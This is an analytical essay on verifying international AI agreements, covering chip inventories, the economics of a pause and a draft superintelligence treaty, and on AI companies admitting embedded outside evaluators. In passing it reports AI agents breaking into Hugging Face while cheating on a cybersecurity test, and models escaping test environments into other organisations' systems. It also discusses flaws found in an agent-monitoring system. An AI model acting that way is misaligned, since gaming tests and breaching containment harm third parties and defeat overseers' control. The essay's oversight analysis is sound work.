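The incident channel is easier to check, but only partly. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's computers, the United States might discover it on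 its own and could then see whether China had given a warning. If an accident stayed inside the laboratory, the United States would have no way to tell that China had failed to report it. The channel could still help prevent a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, just as the missile-launch notices between Washington and Moscow help prevent either side from mistaking a test for one.

### How members would check one another

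Suppose the two countries went further and agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. Each would first declare the serial numbers and locations of its AI chips. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and look for a random sample of the chips on the list. If a site declared 100,000 chips but had moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors looking for 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had moved only 100, the chance would be 26 per cent.

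This tests whether the declaration is correct. To test whether it is complete, verifiers would compare it with the chipmakers' production and sales records. Chinese factories would have to open their records too, since a growing share of China's chips will come from them.

Verifiers would also need to know what the chips were doing, and could use much the same approach as the IAEA did with South Africa's uranium. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, at the rate assumed earlier for training. The operator's records should account for all of that capacity. If they account for only 90 per cent, the remaining 10²⁴ operations would be enough for a training run that some proposals ban. But the gap could also arise because chips broke down or sat idle.

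The operator could falsify the records, so verifiers would need a way to test them. In one method, the operator keeps sealed records of the programs, data and intermediate results as the work proceeds. A verifier later picks a stretch of work at random and repeats it on a computer that both sides trust. If the results differ by more than normal rounding errors, the record is probably false. The monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues propose would help by recording network traffic independently, which would make it harder for the operator to substitute a harmless job afterwards.

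In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of what software it is running. Some chips already on sale can do this, but the feature is mainly meant to reassure customers who rent computing power from a cloud company. A government that owns the chip is a much more capable opponent because it can take the chip apart in a laboratory. Each government would also have to trust that the other's manufacturers had not kept copies of the keys.

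| Check | What it can establish | Can states use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling declared chips | Declared chips are where the list says | Yes, if inspectors have access |
| Comparing lists with factory records | Few chips are missing from the lists | Partly, if chipmakers cooperate |
| Stationing inspectors in data centres | Broadly what the chips are doing | Yes, but inspectors may see secrets |
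| Repeating recorded work | The operator's records are true | Not yet between rivals |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip is running | Not yet against a hostile owner |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify how states use large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features in the chips, two on attached devices, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The overlap is meant to force a state that cheats to defeat several systems at once, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement because inspectors with greater access can often make up for missing technology. This is true, but under the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, greater access also exposes more of a rival's work, and the checks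 that states could use today would expose the most.

### A draft agreement and its outsiders

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a detailed agreement to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it can be made safe, which they think may take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

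The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the upper threshold but only 18 days to reach the lower one.

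The draft also restricts research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model from a permitted amount of computation. The research restrictions would be harder to verify than the limits on chips, because a new idea does not need a large building or much electricity. The coalition would rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and other sources.

Scher and colleagues do not think a pause by the United States and China alone would be enough. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Satellites and power records would not solve this problem, because a data centre too small for them to detect could still reach the draft's upper threshold within days. The coalition would therefore have to persuade other states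 to join, or sufficiently limit their access to chips.

Under the draft, the coalition would first encourage states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It could impose sanctions and visa bans on states that stay out, and it would control exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would "disrupt" the project. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to join once the United States and China have joined and governments better understand the risks.

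Export controls look promising because so few companies make advanced chips. A ban on selling chips to outsiders could start working almost immediately, whereas the chemical convention's trade limits grew stronger only as more states joined. But the states where the manufacturers and their main suppliers are based would have to take part from the start. The most important manufacturer is in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not want it to sign as a state. The draft allows the council to add states with particular influence over AI development, but the United States and China would have to find another way for Taiwan to take part.

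American policy currently works against such a coalition because it mainly targets China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chip sales to China. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that the new rules also cover Chinese companies that rent computing power in third countries. The draft would instead require Washington and Beijing to enforce chip controls together. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China has also said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, which is hard to reconcile with a two-member council.

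### Would coercion bring outsiders in?

Threats have sometimes brought a state into an agreement, as when Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Iraq stopped cooperating once it no longer expected cooperation to end sanctions. A state threatened by the AI coalition for staying out would likewise want to know whether joining would protect it or lead to further demands from the United States and China.

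Coercion can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. A government that expects somebody to disrupt its AI programme has reason to hide it and finish it quickly. If it expects to lose access to foreign chips, it has reason to make its own. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build up its own chip industry. He also thinks China is probably many years behind, and most countries would find it far harder to catch up. This objection is therefore strongest for large, technically advanced states, which are also the outsiders that matter most. Disrupting a project in a state with nuclear weapons could also start a war.

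Scher and colleagues can fairly answer that their agreement would be less discriminatory than the NPT, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. Other governments would still have reason to complain, since the two countries would make the main decisions and own most of the monitored chips. A state might accept the limits but refuse to let two rivals decide whether it had broken them.

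This suggests offering outsiders a real share in running the system, although Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the coalition can change its rules quickly. The timing of the threats also matters. If the main chip-producing states have already joined and are offering useful computing services to members, an outsider can see what it would gain by joining. If the coalition begins with sanctions, the outsider mainly learns that it should depend less on the coalition's members.

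### Why a pause has a clock

Even if every other state joined, the United States and China might not be able to sustain a pause between themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economics working paper, models two countries that stop improving their most advanced AI but continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other. Either might secretly resume development, and the other would need to find out in time to respond.

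The follower normally advances in two ways, through its own research and by learning from the leader. Gan calls the second diffusion, and assumes that it closes about a tenth of the gap in capability each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it approaches. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research has constant speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month and the initial gap is G₀, it catches up after

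T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. Gan sets the numbers in the full model so that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Scher and colleagues' estimate of about six months for an American pause would hold only if the follower could keep up its earlier pace all the way.

In Gan's model, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. Doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. The extra capacity does not increase AI capability while both countries comply. But the later a follower breaks the pause, the more research capacity it has and the faster it closes the same gap.

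| When the follower secretly resumes | Time it needs to catch the leader |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months |
| After 6 months | 10.25 months |
| After 12 months | 8.61 months |
| After 18 months | 7.10 months |
| After 24 months | 5.74 months |

An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating is fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though neither country has broken the agreement and the gap between their models has not changed.

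Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a breakout. In his example, each country values a joint pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. Breaking the pause without being caught in time is worth 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes development and both are back in the race. If the probability of being caught in time is q, a country that breaks out can expect 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q. This is no better than the 2.5 it would get by complying if q is at least 32 per cent.

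The chance of being caught depends on how intensively the countries monitor and how long a breakout takes. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the number of months available to expose it. The chance of being caught in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383/w

If w falls by half, the countries need twice as much monitoring, but they will accept only a limited amount. Before monitoring is counted, each country's payoff is 1.5 higher from cooperation than from a race. In Gan's model, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept an m above about 0.056. That much monitoring is enough only while w is at least 6.89 months. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum after 18.9 months, and the countries would then rather race than accept the monitoring they need.

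| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The problem is worse when the two countries are more alike. A second version of the follower is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. Its research does not slow down as it nears the leader, so at the start of the pause it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, compared with 12.0 for the original follower. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the countries would not pay for that much monitoring, so they could not start a pause.

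Gan's main point about computing power does not depend on these particular figures, but his dates do. He says there is no evidence to guide some of the values he gives to survival and control, and his figure for the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. His test for deterrence is also weak. When the chance of being caught is 32 per cent, a country that breaks out still succeeds 68 times in 100. Cutting that to 10 in 100 would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

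The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits through the full 36 months and then resumes still reaches the final level of capability first, because the follower can no longer learn from it and has much less capacity of its own. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by breaking out. The leader's threat to resume development may also not be credible. When Gan uses the much higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario behind his model, the leader would at first rather fall behind than restart the race. A pause can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

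The model suggests that an agreement should limit the growth of computing power as well as its use. If neither country added chips, a breakout in the second year would take as long as one in the first. Such a freeze would be expensive, since the same chips also serve ordinary customers. Scher and colleagues would track new chips and put them in monitored facilities, but breakout times would still shrink as chips were added if a government could take over the facilities when it left the agreement.

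### A third state outside the pact

Gan models only two countries, so the effect of a third has to be inferred. A third country that had not joined the agreement could, without cheating, continue the work the members had agreed to stop. It could catch up with them even if they verified each other's compliance perfectly.

Suppose the third state is two years behind and has a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, which is what the leader itself had two years earlier. By Gan's assumptions, it then does research at a quarter of the leader's speed. If it learns nothing from the members, his formula for a follower that relies on its own research gives

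T = (1/γ) ln[1 + (1 − e^(−24γ))/0.25] = 24 months

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, (ln 2)/12. In Gan's main example this hardly matters, because the members' own agreement fails after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, their pause could last 31.8 months, and the third state would reach the frontier before then.

If chip controls prevented the third state from adding any computing power from the first day, the same calculation gives about 52 months instead of 24. Both times would be shorter if the third state could learn from the members' published research, steal their models or rent computing power from them. A coalition would therefore have to protect its laboratories and cloud services as well as control chip exports.

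Even before it catches up, the third state could make the members less willing to cooperate. In Gan's example, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both members pause. If the third state's programme raised that to 15 per cent without changing the risks in the other cases, the pause would be worth less and could hold only until about month 8. If the programme instead added five percentage points to the risk whatever the members did, breaking out would also be worth less, and the pause could hold until about month 23.

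The first case seems more likely. A pause gives the outsider time to build a dangerous system, whereas if the members raced, they would probably build one well before the outsider did. This risk also gives each member a reason to distrust the other's concern about outsiders, because a government that wants to leave the pause can always say that a third state is about to catch up, and the other member may have no better information to dispute the claim.

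### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Gan considers the financial cost of monitoring but not the information it reveals. Daley expects a state with a decisive lead to refuse monitoring so as not to warn its rivals. If so, better monitoring can make agreement harder, because a system that detects cheating more reliably may also show the trailing state more exactly what it has to match.

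The effect can be added to Gan's example. Suppose engineers invent a system that cuts the money cost of monitoring from 27m to 17m, but the leader puts the harm from what it reveals at another 20m. Its total cost rises to 37m, and it will pay for less monitoring than before. The pause can then hold only until about month 9 instead of month 18.9, even though the new system is cheaper to run. (The harm is an invented figure.)

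Better information can also remove a reason to cooperate. When two governments each suspect that they are behind, both may want a pause. If monitoring shows one of them that it is well ahead, that government may prefer to keep going. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement, and think that the danger of extinction makes this worthwhile. A government that is less worried about extinction would probably value the lead more.

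Negotiators could reduce the problem by limiting what inspectors report. A verifier can confirm that a model's training stayed below 10²⁴ operations without knowing how good the model is. The records could stay sealed in the host country, where machines would check them and report only whether the training stayed under the limit. If both sides trusted the machines, this would protect the leader without making cheating easier. But this technology is among the least developed of the methods described above. An agreement made before it was ready would have to rely on inspectors who could see far more than whether the other side was complying.

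## AI companies that accept outside checks on their own

An AI company can let outside assessors in without waiting for governments to agree. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to do this whether or not its rivals followed. Its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies should improve their most capable models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he wanted each company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.

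Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models had escaped from test environments into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test new models before and after release, as SC Magazine reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. But a tester who receives a model, much like a nuclear inspector at a declared site, can check what the company hands over but learns little about its other models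 or what happened during training.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-level access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' neural networks.

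Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

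Excluding architecture protects a trade secret, but it may also hide something relevant to safety, since some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. The team's small size is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people will miss things, but a few unpredictable checks can make cheating risky, as they did under START, and METR's team could have a similar effect if it chooses its own questions.

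### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
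| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | First phase covers this run only |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

These projects are useful, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assesses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour. If the worst failures occurred in a different training run, METR could miss all of them, however good its work.

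The assessors also have limited access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

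Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Some rule against publishing unconfirmed claims is reasonable. But an assessor who hears about a problem from an employee would naturally look for confirmation in what staff wrote to each other at the time, and Apollo cannot see those messages. In South Africa, by contrast, IAEA inspectors could check officials' statements against thousands of operating records.

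Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. All three objected to the new terms. One, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. The published terms support the researchers' main complaint, though the three may resent being fired.

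### Who chooses and who pays

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. METR can afford this for now, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

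Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but their joint business gives it a reason to stay on good terms. A smaller firm can keep some distance from AI companies. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

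An evaluator with independent funding still depends on the company for access, so it is not fully independent. A company that dislikes METR's reports can choose another evaluator next time, regardless of who paid for the reports, whereas a state under IAEA safeguards cannot replace the IAEA. AI evaluators would have the same security only if someone other than the company appointed them.

Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several rival companies would be a valuable target for spies. This risk justifies strict security for any information evaluators take with them, but it does not justify letting companies control the evaluators' conclusions.

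### What happens after a bad finding

OpenAI tried a small version of embedded evaluation before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and that the devices it issued them never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

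OpenAI told the outside testers that it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. They could have tested the fixes on a second visit, just as IAEA inspectors return to a plant to check whether its operator has corrected a problem. Without a second visit, the public has to take the company's word that it fixed the flaws the testers found.

METR followed up more thoroughly after reviewing the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together and described the differences. It expected Anthropic to revise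 the public report accordingly, and promised another review if the revision contained anything that materially changed its opinion. This let readers see what outside criticism had changed, although it is easier to check a correction to a document than a repair to a computer system.

An evaluator's main sanction against either company is publicity. This works only if readers can tell whether the evaluator found no problem or a finding was withheld, so METR's right to dispute redactions is important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models but approved which non-public information it could disclose. Under those terms, an evaluator could reach an alarming conclusion and be unable to show the evidence for it.

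### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company is to have:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems;
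- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The board committee gives evaluators access to people with authority over the managers responsible, which publicity alone does not. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

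The accord brought in companies that had made no promise like Amodei's, but its commitments are weaker than his. A company could arguably meet them by having an auditor visit once a year and examine only the controls it chose to show him. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four pilots, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. They plausibly do, although they fall well short of what Altman promised.

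Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have promised employee-like access by early December. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg talked at the White House about multiple layers of auditing and the need for public confidence. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and none appears to have matched Anthropic's offer. Chinese developers would have a particular reason to hesitate if the evaluators were American, since the United States is trying to restrict their access to chips.

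### Europe's code and Illinois' audits

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that offer such models in Europe have duties under the EU's AI Act, and they can sign the code to show how they will meet those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, expects developers to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can find nobody qualified.

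The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers outside evaluation.

Meta is still bound by the Act even though it refused to sign the code. The Commission says that a company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, could put states that stayed outside it at a disadvantage but could not bind them.

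Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, whether or not they signed the White House accord or admitted evaluators voluntarily. Under a voluntary scheme, as with the Additional Protocol, those most worth checking can refuse. The law therefore matters most for companies that would otherwise decline, though it can do little about a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

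Audits required by law can still be poor. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find very difficult to game if they wanted to. A company also has months to prepare for an annual audit, whereas an embedded evaluator may be present when something goes wrong. Legal requirements and voluntary access could work well together, with the law setting a minimum for every company and voluntary arrangements used to test what closer access can reveal.

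In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants federal law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He thinks federal law should set a minimum and let states demand more in most areas. Otherwise, Congress could replace Illinois' audits with something weaker.

### Does a first mover draw others in?

Altman's pledge is the best evidence that one company's safety commitment can lead others to follow, since it came on the day of Amodei's essay and echoed its wording. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier example, in which Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and other leading companies followed with their own versions. Amodei thinks this happens partly because companies compete for staff. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety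 practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

OpenAI faced other pressures besides Anthropic's example. The Hugging Face attack had led to demands for outside scrutiny, and OpenAI's first pilot with METR and Redwood began more than seven weeks before Amodei's essay. By the time OpenAI announced the larger programme, California was suing it over that attack and other incidents. As with the matching nuclear cuts of 1991, the two companies may have taken similar steps largely because they faced the same problem.

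Anthropic probably led OpenAI to promise more, and sooner, than it otherwise would have, but OpenAI matched the general promise more closely than the specific terms. Charles Osgood's scheme depended on steps the other side could check, and a pledge of "employee-like access" is hard to check until somebody defines it. An outsider can compare whether companies let evaluators read internal messages, talk to any employee and publish without approval, and could hold a company that copies another's pledge to each of these terms.

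### What it costs to go first

Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Even if this is true, admitting evaluators may not have been one of those sacrifices. The known drawbacks for the company are the staff time required, the risk of a leak and the chance of an embarrassing report. No published evidence shows that Anthropic lost customers or delayed a model because METR was there.

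The negotiations show that the companies expected some drawbacks. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets, though a source said Anthropic later became more flexible. The companies would fear leaks even if every rival admitted evaluators, so only some of the drawbacks come from going first. The main one is bad publicity for flaws that all the companies share but only the open company has revealed. Observers on only one side of a border can similarly make their host look worse than its neighbour.

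Openness may also help a company attract staff and reassure customers, and a company that already has outside evaluators would spend less than its rivals to comply with a law requiring them. Amodei may be calling for legislation because he wants competitors to share a real burden, or because he expects the law to burden them more than Anthropic. The evidence fits both explanations. The cost of openness would be much clearer if an evaluator's finding led Anthropic to postpone a profitable model while its competitors released theirs.

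### Is access withdrawn when it hurts?

No embedded evaluator is publicly known to have lost access by early December, but METR's team at Anthropic had been in place for less than two months and OpenAI's new pilots for less than three weeks. OpenAI's summer pilot is mildly encouraging because the evaluators found serious flaws and OpenAI still signed another agreement with METR three months later.

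Companies have weakened related promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without specifying the fourth as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment, and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. Altman's pledge became narrower during negotiations over access, before the new evaluators had reported anything. In December Mowshowitz judged that neither company had fully delivered employee-like access, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

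Short contracts make withdrawal easier. Suppose a damaging report would cost a company H, the chance of one in the next period is p, and ending the evaluators' access would cost R in lost trust and other benefits. The company gains by keeping them only while

pH < R

With invented values of H = 20 and R = 6, the company keeps the evaluators as long as the chance of a damaging report is below 30 per cent. If the contract is about to expire, the company can let it lapse instead of expelling them, so R might be only 1, and the company would prefer to let them go once the chance exceeded 5 per cent. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are reasonable for a first trial, but a company that wanted outsiders to trust the access it gives would make the arrangement open-ended and let the evaluators publish their own account of why it ended.
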